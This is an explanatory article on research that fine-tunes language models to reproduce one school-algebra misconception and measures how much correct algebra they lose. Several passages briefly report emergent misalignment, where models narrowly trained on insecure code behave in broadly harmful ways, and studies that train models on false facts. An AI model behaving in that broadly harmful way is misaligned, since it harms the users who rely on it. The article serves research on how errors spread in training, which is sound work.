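# How a narrow error trained into a language model spreads, and how correct examples confine it

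## What does it mean for a model to learn an error, and where should the error stop?

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then on a smaller set of examples of the answers they want. This further training can be narrow, such as a few hundred worked problems from one area of mathematics, and still change how the model answers questions that look nothing like the examples. If the examples contain a mistake, the mistake or the damage it causes can appear in those answers too.

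The best-known case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment, where a model trained only on a narrow kind of bad output behaves in broadly harmful ways.

School algebra is a milder case, with the large advantage that anyone can work out beforehand which equations a given wrong rule affects and exactly which wrong answer it produces. Researchers at Rice University, ETH Zurich and the University of Central Florida have used this to teach language models a single algebraic mistake and then measure what else changed.

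### Training on answers

Their method is instruction tuning, which means further training on pairs of a request and the answer the model should give. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the conventional version as a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\frac{\sum_i \sum_j \log P\left(r_i^{(j)} \mid p_i,\, r_i^{(1)}, \dots, r_i^{(j-1)}\right)}{\sum_i |r_i|}$$

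Here $p_i$ is the *i*-th request, $r_i^{(j)}$ is the *j*-th token (a word or part of a word) of its answer, and $|r_i|$ is the number of tokens in that answer. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to each answer token, given the request and the answer tokens before it. The sum has no terms for the request's tokens.

Suppose a model is trained to answer an equation with a worked solution whose second line is wrong. Training raises the probability of that line just as it would for a correct one. The loss has no term that marks the line as a mistake or specifies which equations the mistake applies to. If every training example contains a bracket, the loss puts no direct constraint on equations without brackets. The model's behaviour on those equations depends on how it generalises, which only an experiment can determine.

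### Why anyone would want a model that errs

The practical motive comes from education, where developers can use simulated pupils to test tutoring software on thousands of conversations, and trainee teachers can use them to practise diagnosis before they meet a class. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) evaluated five AI mathematics tutors in more than 5,000 dialogues with simulated pupils. It also raises the question of how realistic such pupils are.

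The easy way to simulate a pupil is to tell an ordinary model that it is a pupil who has just given a certain wrong answer. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) found that pupils simulated this way give up their mistakes far too easily. The paper tested seven models with three kinds of teacher feedback: a comment on the pupil's misconception, a comment on a different misconception from the same area, and a statement only that the answer was wrong. A pupil who holds a misconception should drop it mainly in response to the comment that addresses it. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, switched to the correct answer on arithmetic problems 91% of the time after the relevant comment, 89% after the irrelevant one and 73% after the statement that the answer was wrong. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the figures were 94%, 93% and 92%.

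The models seem to have just solved the problem again whenever anyone objected. The test put them at a slight disadvantage, because the prompt contained the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. That could explain why they failed to tell relevant comments from irrelevant ones, but not why a bare "wrong" worked so often. Fine-tuning on examples of the desired reactions helped a good deal. Do and colleagues score each model by its rate of switching after the relevant comment minus the average of its rates after the other two, on a scale from −1 to 1, and fine-tuning raised this score by as much as 0.56. So there is a case for training the misconception into the model.

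A simulated pupil also has to get some things right. *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (Sonkar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adaptive testing, where software picks each question to find the limit of what a pupil knows. A model that fails at everything is no use for this, because the software would have no limit to find.

### Mistakes that follow a rule

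The idea that a pupil's mistakes may follow a rule goes back to the 1970s. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher had thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. When a word problem called for 2,975 + 1,828, he answered 3,191. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote the 1 he should have carried and dropped the other digit: 5 + 8 is 13, so he wrote 1; 7 + 2 is 9; 9 + 8 is 17, so he wrote 1 again; 2 + 1 is 3. The teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. The boy made the same error in multiplication, and he rarely slipped in following his own procedure.

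Brown and colleagues turned this into a game, BUGGY, in which a computer plays a pupil with one such fault, or "bug". The player sets problems, studies the wrong answers and forms a theory. The program then tests the theory by asking the player to answer five new problems as the pupil would. It tries to choose three that the pupil would get wrong because of the bug and two that the pupil would still get right. To pass, the player has to know where the bug makes no difference. The experiments on language models, nearly fifty years later, have much the same requirement.

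Twenty-four student teachers played the game for about an hour and a half. They correctly explained 55 of 168 sets of errors that followed a rule before playing, and 75 afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so some of that gain may have come from practice at the test.

Derek Sleeman, who studied 14- and 15-year-olds learning algebra in Leeds, used the word "mal-rule". His *Mis-generalization* (1984) defines a manipulative mal-rule as a correct rule with one stage left out or replaced by a wrong operation. A pupil who turns 4x = 6 into x = 6 has remembered that x should stand alone but left out the division. The language-model experiments take their errors largely from Sleeman's work and from a taxonomy of algebra mal-rules that Stephen Payne and Helen Squibb published in 1990. More recently, *MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turned 101 documented mal-rules from school mathematics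 into executable programs.

Sleeman also had a theory of where some mal-rules come from, which is directly relevant to language models. A pupil sees a teacher go from 3x = 6 to x = 6/3. The pupil may infer that one divides the number on the right by the number on the left. But "divide the larger number by the smaller" fits the example just as well, and the two rules give different answers only on an equation like 6x = 3, where the correct answer is 1/2 and the wrong rule gives 2. Worked examples seldom fit only one rule. Sleeman advised including some examples that contradict the mal-rules pupils are known to form.

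### The equations

Collecting enough real mistakes to train a model would be difficult, because school assessments usually record final answers without the working and some misconceptions are far more common than others. Sonkar and colleagues therefore wrote a program, MalAlgoPy, that generates both the equations and the mistakes. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version called MalAlgoLib.

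The program handles linear equations in one unknown and sorts them by form into 16 types, T1 to T16. The types are nodes in a graph, and each arrow between them is a single correct step, such as expanding a bracket, that turns an equation into one of a simpler type. All paths end at T1, the form *Ax* = *B*. A misconception is an alternative arrow that represents an error at one step, after which the solution continues correctly to the end. The program can follow the arrows to write out, line by line, both the correct solution of an equation and the solution of a pupil who holds a given misconception.

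The equation 3x = 2(4x + 5) is of type T9. Expanding the bracket gives 3x = 8x + 10, which is of type T7. Collecting the x terms on the left gives −5x = 10, so x = −2.

When solving 3x = 2(4x + 5), a pupil with misconception M2 multiplies only the x term by the number outside the bracket. This gives 3x = 8x + 5, and correct working from there gives x = −1. A pupil with misconception M8 multiplies only the constant, which gives 3x = 4x + 10 and x = −10. The equation 4x = 3 + 9, which is of type T2, has no bracket, so neither misconception applies and both pupils should find x = 3.

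Some other misconceptions in the library behave differently on the same two equations:

| Rule | What the pupil does | 3x = 2(4x + 5) | 4x = 3 + 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | x = −2 | x = 3 |
| M1 | adds the number outside the bracket instead of multiplying by it | x = −7 | x = 3 |
| M2 | multiplies only the x term | x = −1 | x = 3 |
| M8 | multiplies only the constant | x = −10 | x = 3 |
| M14 | subtracts where the equation has a plus sign | x = −2 | x = −1.5 |
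| M19 | turns *Ax* = *B* into x = *A* + *B* | x = 5 | x = 16 |
| M20 | turns *Ax* = *B* into x = *B* | x = 10 | x = 12 |

Sonkar and colleagues describe M8 inconsistently. Their table of misconceptions defines it as above, with only the constant multiplied, and Liu and colleagues repeat that definition. But a figure caption in the Sonkar paper describes M8 as multiplying only the first term, which is M2. The definition in the table is the one to follow. Both papers also give the total as 20 misconceptions but list 19.

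For every misconception, the designers list the "applicable" types, meaning those whose solution contains the step that the misconception alters. For M2 and M8 these are T9 and T12, as a teacher would expect. (T12 is a bracket with a further number in front, as in 3x = 4 + 2(4x + 5).) The list for M14 is less obvious, because it contains only T2 and T4. Anyone who solves 3x = 4 + 2(4x + 5) must also add 4 and 10 at some point, and a pupil who subtracts instead of adding could easily do so there. By the designers' list, a model that made this mistake would have carried M14 too far, though a teacher might think it had learned M14 rather well.

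### Measuring the error and its limits

Both papers use the same four measures. *P* is the set of all problem types, and α(*M*) is the set of types to which misconception *M* applies. For a model *A* and a type *T*, MA(*A*, *M*, *T*) is the share of type-*T* problems on which the model gives exactly the answer the misconception predicts, and CA(*A*, *T*) is the share it solves correctly. The researchers estimate these shares from 500 test problems of each type.

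Misconception accuracy is the average over the applicable types:

$$\mathrm{MA}(A,M)=\frac{1}{|\alpha(M)|}\sum_{T\in\alpha(M)}\mathrm{MA}(A,M,T)$$

Correct accuracy comes in three versions, one for applicable types, one for non-applicable types and one for all types together:

$$\mathrm{CA}_{A}(A,M)=\frac{1}{|\alpha(M)|}\sum_{T\in\alpha(M)}\mathrm{CA}(A,T)$$

$$\mathrm{CA}_{NA}(A,M)=\frac{1}{|P\setminus\alpha(M)|}\sum_{T\notin\alpha(M)}\mathrm{CA}(A,T)$$

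$$\mathrm{OCA}(A)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{T\in P}\mathrm{CA}(A,T)$$

A student model, in the terms of Liu and colleagues, is a model trained to hold one misconception. It must meet two conditions:

$$\mathrm{MA}(A,M)\ge 90\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{CA}_{NA}(A,M)\ge 90\%$$

The model has to make the mistake almost everywhere it applies (measured by MA) and solve almost everything else correctly (measured by CA_NA). An ordinary model that is good at algebra passes on CA_NA and fails on MA. Training on erroneous examples alone can raise MA to the required level, but it pushes CA_NA below that level. Liu and colleagues also define a tutor model, which must reproduce many misconceptions and still solve every type correctly when asked.

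CA_A has no threshold, since a student model should do badly on problems where the misconception applies. This also makes a fall in OCA hard to interpret on its own, because OCA is an average of CA_A and CA_NA, weighted by how many problem types the misconception covers. M1, for example, covers four of the 16 types. A model that makes the M1 mistake on 90% of those problems can solve at most 10% of them correctly, so its OCA cannot exceed 77.5% even if it solves everything else. Part of any fall in OCA is therefore an intended effect of the training, while a fall in CA_NA is damage, at least where the list of applicable types is sound.

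CA_NA also doesn't show what kind of mistake a model made. It counts only correct answers, so it falls by the same amount whether the model applies a bracket rule to an equation with no bracket or writes nonsense. MA can't distinguish these mistakes either, because the researchers compute it only on applicable types.

On a single problem, even the predicted wrong answer may not show which rule the model used. For 3x = 2(x + 5), the correct answer is 10. M2 gives 3x = 2x + 5, so x = 5, and M8 gives 3x = x + 10, so x = 5. Brown and colleagues found pairs of distinct bugs in children's arithmetic that produce identical answers on every problem. M2 and M8, however, give different answers on most equations, so a high MA over hundreds of test problems is decent evidence that the model has learned the intended rule.

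The two conditions describe an idealised pupil with one stable fault. Sleeman's pupils were often less consistent than a 90% threshold implies. Many used a rule correctly in simple equations but got it wrong in harder ones, and some switched between several methods for the same kind of problem. The idealised pupil suits an experiment on where a trained error ends up, because any departure from the pattern is easy to see, but meeting the two conditions is weaker evidence that a model would be useful in teacher training.

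The condition on CA_NA is meaningless for four of the misconceptions. M19, M20, M21 and M22 all alter the last step, from *Ax* = *B* to a value for x, and every equation in the library includes that step. These misconceptions therefore apply to all 16 types, which leaves no non-applicable types, and the formula for CA_NA divides zero by zero. A model that has fully learned M20 should get practically every equation wrong, and its answers to these equations could not show whether the mistake had spread too far. Only the other 15 misconceptions on the list can test whether an error stays within its boundary.

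## What happens when a model is trained only on the error?

The most direct way to build a student model is to take a model that can already solve equations and train it only on many examples of one mistake. Sonkar, Chen and colleagues did this in their 2024 algebra study with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In 2026 Liu and colleagues repeated the work on the same model and on two smaller ones, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which have about 4 billion parameters each. The models learned the mistake, but they also lost much of their ability to solve equations where it doesn't apply.

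### The training runs

The researchers first taught each model algebra, because a model that was already poor at it could not show any damage. They trained it on 2,000 correct worked solutions for each of the 16 problem types, 32,000 in all, which brought OCA to at least 90%. Starting from this model, they did separate training runs with 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 worked solutions. These runs used only solutions that contained the same misconception, and only equations of the types to which it applies. Finally, they tested each model on 8,000 problems covering all 16 types.

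The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was 2 × 10⁻⁵. Training used batches of 16 examples and ran for three epochs, or passes through the data. At these settings, 100 examples give only about 20 updates, while 3,200 give 600. Runs with more data therefore also had more updates, and the results can't separate the two effects. A misconception that seems to need 800 examples may need 800 different equations, or it may just need 150 updates.

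### One misconception from start to finish

After 100 examples of M1 (adding the number outside a bracket instead of multiplying by it), Llama-3.1-8B gave the M1 answer on 0.81% of the problems where M1 applies. Its accuracy had already fallen, which MA alone would not show. The model now solved only 31.1% of the applicable problems and 64.1% of the non-applicable ones. M1 covers four of the 16 types, so a model with an OCA of 90% must have a CA_NA of at least 86.7%, even if it solves every applicable problem. About 20 updates had thus lowered Llama's accuracy by more than 22 percentage points on equations that M1 does not affect, before it regularly made the M1 mistake.

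The model's answers to the applicable problems were also odd at this stage. About 68% were neither correct nor what it would have got by making the M1 mistake and then working correctly to the end.

With 800 examples, MA reached 89.65%, just short of the 90% that a student model needs. With 3,200 examples, CA_A had fallen to 0.2%, as intended. But CA_NA had also fallen, to 19.8%, which means the model got about four out of five equations wrong where the mistake did not apply.

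The 2024 paper is inconsistent about one of these figures. Its text describes the fall from 64.1% to 19.8% as a fall in M1's OCA, but its appendix gives an OCA of 53.98% at 100 examples. The numbers make more sense if 64.1% is CA_NA. With four applicable types and twelve others, OCA would then be:

$$\frac{4 \times 31.1\% + 12 \times 64.1\%}{16} \approx 55.9\%$$

This is within two points of the figure in the appendix and eight points below the one in the text. Rounding can't explain all of the two-point gap, and I see no obvious source for the rest. The same calculation for 3,200 examples gives an OCA of about 15%.

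Stopping training sooner often prevents emergent misalignment while keeping most of the narrow behaviour. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models to write insecure code and saved each model every five updates. Broad misalignment appeared in seven combinations of model and random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run). In five of the seven, an earlier saved version had already acquired at least 90% of the coding behaviour and showed no significant misalignment. With M1 the order is reversed. CA_NA is already far below 90% at the smallest amount of data, when MA is still close to zero, and it is even lower by the time MA is high. No amount of the same data gives a model that meets both conditions. Adding correct examples does much better, as a later section describes.

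The comparison is rough, though, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured misalignment relative to a model trained on secure code. Their measure therefore excludes any harm from fine-tuning itself, which the algebra figures include.

### Why the curve is S-shaped

Liu and colleagues plot MA against the number of erroneous examples and find that for many misconceptions the curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again. Gradual learning would also produce this shape, so the steep part does not show that the model learned the rule suddenly.

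Suppose that at the critical step the model has two candidate lines, the correct one and the one M1 calls for. It gives each a score, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the scores into probabilities. If *z* is the wrong line's score minus the correct line's score, then

$$P(\text{wrong line}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This probability is 0.7% at *z* = −5, 12% at −2, 88% at 2 and 99% at 5. So if training raises *z* at a constant pace, the share of wrong lines rises slowly at first, quickly between *z* = −2 and 2, and then slowly again. If M1's figures of 0.81% and 89.65% are treated as probabilities of this kind, they correspond to *z* of about −4.8 and 2.2, on either side of the range where the share rises quickly.

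In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) provide some direct evidence for this mechanism. They trained five models to finish sentences with a particular word that had a close rival, such as "shame" rather than "guilt". After every update, they measured how far the right word led its rival, adjusting for how similar the model's internal representations of the two words were. On several sentences the lead jumped within one update. It still jumped when they kept those representations fixed throughout training, so a sudden change in the representations could not be the cause. They traced the jump to the step that converts scores into probabilities. They tested ten hand-picked sentences and warn against applying the numbers to ordinary instruction tuning, but the conversion is the same in any model of this kind.

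The scoring probably makes the curve steeper. MA counts only exact final answers, so the model has to write the wrong line and then make no other mistake. If it writes the wrong line with probability *p* and then finishes correctly with probability *r*, MA is roughly *p* × *r*. At 100 examples the model was failing on more than a third of the equations M1 does not touch, so *r* may well have been low. Some of the solutions counted as misses could have contained the M1 step followed by a different error. Researchers have made the same argument about *emergent* abilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that all-or-nothing scores show sharp jumps where the probabilities of individual tokens change smoothly.

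But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, finds that some jumps remain when researchers switch to smoother measures. Settling the question for M1 would require the probability of the wrong line after each amount of training, and Liu and colleagues report only scores for final answers. A sudden insight is possible, but the curve gives no particular reason to believe in one.

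### Some mistakes do far more damage than others

The misconceptions differ widely in how fast the model learns them and how much other ability it loses. M20, where the pupil turns *Ax* = *B* into *x* = *B*, takes only 100 examples. M14 and M15, which swap addition and subtraction, take many more, though all three look equally simple. M20 may be faster to learn because the model only has to copy a number that is already there, while for M14 it has to subtract where it has had a lot of practice adding. This is a guess that neither study tests.

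For the damage, the useful comparison is CA_NA after 3,200 examples:

| Misconception | What the pupil does | Applicable types | CA_NA |
|---|---|---|---|
| M6 | gets a sign wrong when expanding a bracket with a negative number in front | T9, T12 | 58.5% |
| M2 | multiplies only the x term in a bracket | T9, T12 | 49.7% |
| M1 | adds the number outside a bracket instead of multiplying | T8, T9, T10, T12 | 19.8% |
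| M17 and M18 | replaces *A* + *B*, or *A* − *B*, with *B* − *A* | T2, T4 | 13.4% |

The number of types a misconception covers does not explain these differences, since M2, M6, M17 and M18 each cover two. M2 and M6 cover the same two types, so their CA_NA is an average over the same 14 types. M6's CA_NA is still almost nine points higher.

The content of the mistake seems a better explanation. M17 and M18 change how the model adds or subtracts two numbers, which most of the longer solutions require, while M6 changes only how it handles a sign in one kind of bracket. If this explanation is right, M1 should do about as little damage as M2, because both are bracket mistakes, but it does far more. Perhaps replacing multiplication with addition disturbs more of the model's algebra than leaving out one multiplication does, though with so few cases, almost any explanation of this kind can be made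 to fit.

Chance may also explain some of the gaps. Liu and colleagues do not report repeating a run with a different random seed, and fine-tuning results can depend on the seed. Three of the 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained showed emergent misalignment with one seed and not with the other. I would not read much into the nine-point gap between M2 and M6, but the 45-point gap between M6 and the pair M17 and M18 is harder to attribute to chance.

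Even M6, the mildest case in the table, leaves CA_NA more than 30 points below the threshold.

### The limits of the test bed

The 2026 study makes it less likely that the result is specific to one model, but it is a limited check. It shares some authors with the first study and uses the same training settings and the same family of generated equations. It plots the error-only curves only for Llama-3.1-8B, for five misconceptions, and reports a similar pattern for Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B.

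Using only computer-generated linear equations makes the scoring exact, but it also makes the task unusually uniform. A model that has just been trained on hundreds of nearly identical solutions to bracket problems might do badly on other equations even if those solutions had been correct.

The error-only experiments have no control model trained on the same number of correct solutions to the same equations, so they can't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of additional training. Work on false facts shows how much such a control can matter. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on text that gave the wrong capitals for certain countries, then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects. Accuracy fell in 49 subjects and by 4.39 points overall. A model trained on matching text with the right capitals fell almost as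 far, and the difference of 0.31 points was within the range of chance. In a second experiment, on a fact about the spleen, a loss of 8 points shrank to 0.2 when measured against the same kind of control. Nearly all the loss in both experiments came from the additional training rather than the false content.

An earlier experiment in another subject points the other way. Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024), in *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, used 648 conversations between a tutor and a pupil about college biology. They trained one version of Vicuna, an open model, to write the pupil's replies, which often contained misconceptions, and another version to write the tutor's. They did this at two sizes, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested the results on general benchmarks:

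| Benchmark | Size | Before training | Trained on tutor | Trained on pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 7B | 53.2% | 52.1% | 40.6% |
| ARC (school science) | 13B | 57.1% | 57.3% | 46.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common false beliefs) | 7B | 50.3% | 52.3% | 36.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common false beliefs) | 13B | 51.5% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| MMLU | 7B | 51.0% | 51.3% | 50.8% |
| MMLU | 13B | 56.7% | 57.0% | 57.1% |

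Training on the tutor's replies, which served as the control, did almost no harm, while training on the pupil's replies lowered scores by more than ten points on two of the three tests. However, a pupil's replies differ from a tutor's in more than their mistakes. They are presumably less fluent and less confident, and a model that learns to write like that may lose marks for reasons unrelated to any misconception. The pupil's replies also mixed correct statements with errors of many kinds, so this experiment did not simply repeat the algebra one in another subject. Even so, the result makes it harder to believe that the algebra losses are *entirely* a side effect of additional training.

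Mathematics may also be an especially fragile subject. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their model on false capitals, five MMLU subjects lost at least ten points, including abstract algebra, elementary mathematics and college mathematics. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes eight models fine-tuned on data about human behaviour. Mathematical reasoning suffered most in that study too, with significant losses on school word problems in six of the eight models. If almost any fine-tuning tends to damage mathematical ability, experiments on equations will show bigger losses than the same experiments would in history or grammar.

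No published study appears to have repeated the error-only runs on larger models or with single misconceptions in another subject. In one of the closest studies, *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) also trained models on mathematical misconceptions, but tested them on simulating wrong answers, identifying the misconception behind an answer, and writing plausible wrong options for multiple-choice tests. None of these tasks would reveal a loss of accuracy on unaffected problems. Another, *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), covers 30 misconceptions about Python but uses prompts, which do not change the model's parameters.

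It is also unclear from related results what to expect of larger models. In the study of human-behaviour data, the loss on word problems was 25 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 12 points for one with 14 billion, which suggests that larger models are less affected. In the biology experiment, the losses were similar at 7 and 13 billion. Larger models may even be more prone to emergent misalignment, since Schreiber and Goldstein found it on both seeds only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

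Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models, of 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 13 narrow datasets and found no clear relation between size and misalignment. The most affected model had 14 billion parameters. They measured general ability separately, and only two models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, lost more than five points. A model that loses this little on general tests could still lose much more on problems close to its training data, which are the kind used in the algebra studies. The effect of 3,200 examples of M1 on a model many times the size of Llama-3.1-8B is unknown.

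## Does the error spread, or does the model forget what it knew?

CA_NA counts only correct answers, so its fall can't show that models "overgeneralize" the error to problems where it should not apply, which is how Liu and colleagues explain it. After training on 3,200 examples of M1, Llama-3.1-8B got about 4,800 of the 6,000 non-applicable test problems wrong, but neither algebra study reports what those wrong answers were.

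The model may be using M1 on those problems, but M1 needs a number in front of a bracket, so it doesn't apply to many equations. The model may instead have learned a related but looser rule. One such rule in the library is M16, which replaces a product with a sum and applies to type T3, where M1 does not. A model that had switched from M1 to M16 would turn 2x = 3 × 4 into 2x = 7, and its CA_NA would fall. Or the training may have damaged the model's algebra, in which case the wrong answers would follow no particular rule. Even then, the model could have lost the old skill, or it could still have the skill but not be using it.

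### Damage without the misconception

After 100 examples of M1, the model almost never gave the M1 answer, yet its CA_NA had already fallen by more than 22 points. The fully learned rule is unlikely to have caused that loss, because the model would have had to use M1 on over a fifth of the problems where it doesn't apply while almost never using it where it does.

M14 and M15, which swap addition and subtraction, show the same pattern. Sonkar and colleagues report them together in the algebra study, with an MA of 1.04% and an OCA of 63.72% after 100 examples. Together they apply to only two of the 16 types, so CA_NA was at most 72.8%, the value if the model failed every problem of those two types. Before the error training, CA_NA was at least 88.6%.

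The clearest case is M4, which turns *A*(*B* × *C*) into *A* × *B* × *A* × *C*. A pupil who holds it works out 2(3 × 6) as 2 × 3 × 2 × 6 and gets 72 instead of 36. M4 applies only to type T8, so a model that learned it perfectly and lost nothing else could have an OCA of 93.75%. In the runs, MA reached only 9.38% at 3,200 examples, while OCA fell from 79.50% to 18.77%. The model therefore solved at most about 20% of the problems of the other 15 types. On T8, about 87% of its answers were neither correct nor what M4 predicts.

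The model may have learned more of M4 than its low MA indicates. M5, the other misconception it hardly acquired, also makes the pupil multiply by the outside number twice. This produces large products, such as 3,528 instead of 504 for 7(8 × 9). The model may often have written the M4 line and then made an arithmetic mistake, which MA would count as a miss. But this could explain only the results on T8. According to the designers' list, M4 doesn't apply to the other 15 types, and the model failed on those as well.

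Fully formed misconceptions, applied to the wrong problems, therefore probably didn't cause most of the loss in these three cases. This is an inference from average scores, because nobody has published the wrong answers themselves. The averages don't rule out a looser faulty habit such as M16.

A spreading rule is more plausible for M17 and M18, which reverse the order of a sum or difference. The library solves a T9 equation using T7 and T2, and T2 is one of the types where M17 and M18 apply. A model that replaced *A* + *B* with *B* − *A* wherever it could would get many T9 equations wrong by following its rule. CA_NA is very low after training on M17 and M18, at 13.4% after 3,200 examples. But it is also only about 20% after training on M4, which has no such overlap, so the low score is weak evidence that the rule spread.

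### The Student Data Paradox

The worry that imitating pupils could harm a model predates the algebra experiments. In the biology study described earlier, Sonkar and colleagues called this the "Student Data Paradox", because a tutoring model needs to learn from pupils' mistakes but becomes less reliable when it does. Besides the losses on ARC and TruthfulQA, they found smaller losses on HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises unsupported statements in a dialogue, and on MemoTrap, in which the model must end a well-known proverb in an unfamiliar way.

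Their remedy was a pair of "hallucination tokens", special markers that they placed at the beginning and end of every pupil reply in the training data. The idea was that the model would connect the pupil's way of answering with the markers and answer normally when they were absent. The table compares models trained with and without the markers, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Loss without markers, 7B | Regained with markers, 7B | Loss without markers, 13B | Regained with markers, 13B |
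|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 12.6 | 4.9 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 13.5 | 8.0 | 16.5 | 7.8 |
| HaluEval | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| MemoTrap | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The 13B result on MemoTrap is best ignored, because training on the tutor's replies lowered the score almost as much (1.1 points). On the other tests the markers helped, and on HaluEval they removed nearly all of the loss, or more than all of it. The training replies contained the same mistakes with and without markers. If learning those mistakes simply overwrote the model's knowledge, two extra symbols around each reply should have made little difference. So at least part of the damage seems to have come from the model answering like a pupil without being asked to.

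Most of the loss on ARC remained after the remedy, however, and Sonkar and colleagues did not establish what caused the remaining loss. The markers also enclosed whole replies, including the correct parts, so they identified who was speaking but not which statements were false.

### Forgetting does not need errors

The experiment with capital cities showed that a model can lose accuracy even if everything in its new training data is correct. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model of 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The forgetting disappeared when they used a form of replay, mixing the new training data with examples of the earlier tasks that the model had generated itself.

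Most of the error-only algebra runs have the same structure, in that they train on only a few types of equation and include nothing to maintain the model's performance on the rest. The learning rate also matters, since Marek and colleagues found that a lower rate reduces forgetting but needs more updates to learn the new material. Both algebra studies used a single rate, so how much it contributed is unknown.

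A sharp drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that a skill is gone. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

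To find out whether the model still had the facts, they retrained copies of it on half of the old questions for one epoch and tested them on the other half. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies taken after the first 150 updates of the new training scored nearly 100%, and copies taken at the end scored 96%. The model had kept the facts but no longer produced them when asked.

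The evidence is less clear for mathematical reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on solutions to school word problems. Accuracy was 43.61% with correct solutions and 13.80% when every solution was corrupted. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then brought both versions to about 60%. The corrupted solutions had done no lasting harm, but this second stage was long and used the same kind of problem, so the model may have relearned the reasoning.

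### Why old answers can vanish before new ones appear

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism that would fit the odd timing of the M1 result. In their experiments, the model lost access to old facts well before it had learned the new ones. They reproduced this in a small network that stores each fact as a key (the question) and a value (the answer). The key of fact *i* is

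$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where *μ* is a part that all keys share, *eᵢ* is a part specific to the fact, and *α* sets how much they have in common. Training on new facts changes the internal state *hₐ* of an old fact *a* at a rate of approximately

$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here *δ̄* is the average error signal from the new facts. It doesn't depend on which old fact *a* is, so all the old states move in the same direction. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, this common shift makes the network favour that part for old questions too. The differences between the old states remain mostly intact. The network takes longer to learn each new fact individually, so the old answers disappear before it has learned the new ones.

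Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix in OLMo 2 1B, a trained language model. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

The model presumably uses much of the same internal processing for all equations written and solved in the same format, so twenty updates on M1 solutions could shift how it handles all of them before it has learned M1. The work on OLMo also suggests why the damage kept growing. When the new facts were arbitrary, training eventually reversed much of the shift by itself. When something about the question helped predict the answer, as a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, the shift stayed useful and the old facts did not return. M1 examples all follow one rule, so they resemble the second case. This is only an analogy, because recalling a fact is different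 from carrying out a procedure, and nobody has looked for a common shift in the algebra models.

Liu and colleagues' tutor model learned ten misconceptions at once without a drop in its OCA, which fits this account better than plain overwriting. Evidently, a model can learn many errors without losing correct algebra.

### Had the first algebra lessons left the skill fragile?

The researchers had trained each model intensively on correct algebra just before introducing the errors. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) shows that the way a model is trained on a skill can affect how much of it survives later training. One version of Qwen3.5-9B-Base was trained on 579 correct solutions to competition problems, about eight times each. Another was trained on 4,480 different solutions once each, in the same number of updates. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After one epoch of ordinary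 instruction tuning on unrelated material, the first version fell to 86.0%, while the second's score did not drop. Harsher later training lowered the first version's score to as little as 22.5%.

A third version was trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a new solution each time, and it was unharmed. The harm therefore came from repeating the same texts rather than from the small number of problems.

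The algebra models probably saw each correct solution three times, if the three epochs given in the studies also apply to this first stage. At 3.3 passes, the 9B model was still nearly unharmed, but two other models in the study already showed clear damage. One of them, with 35 billion parameters, lost 16.6 points in one of the harsh tests. So repetition may have contributed, though the algebra runs had 32,000 different solutions, far more than the few hundred that Sheikh repeated.

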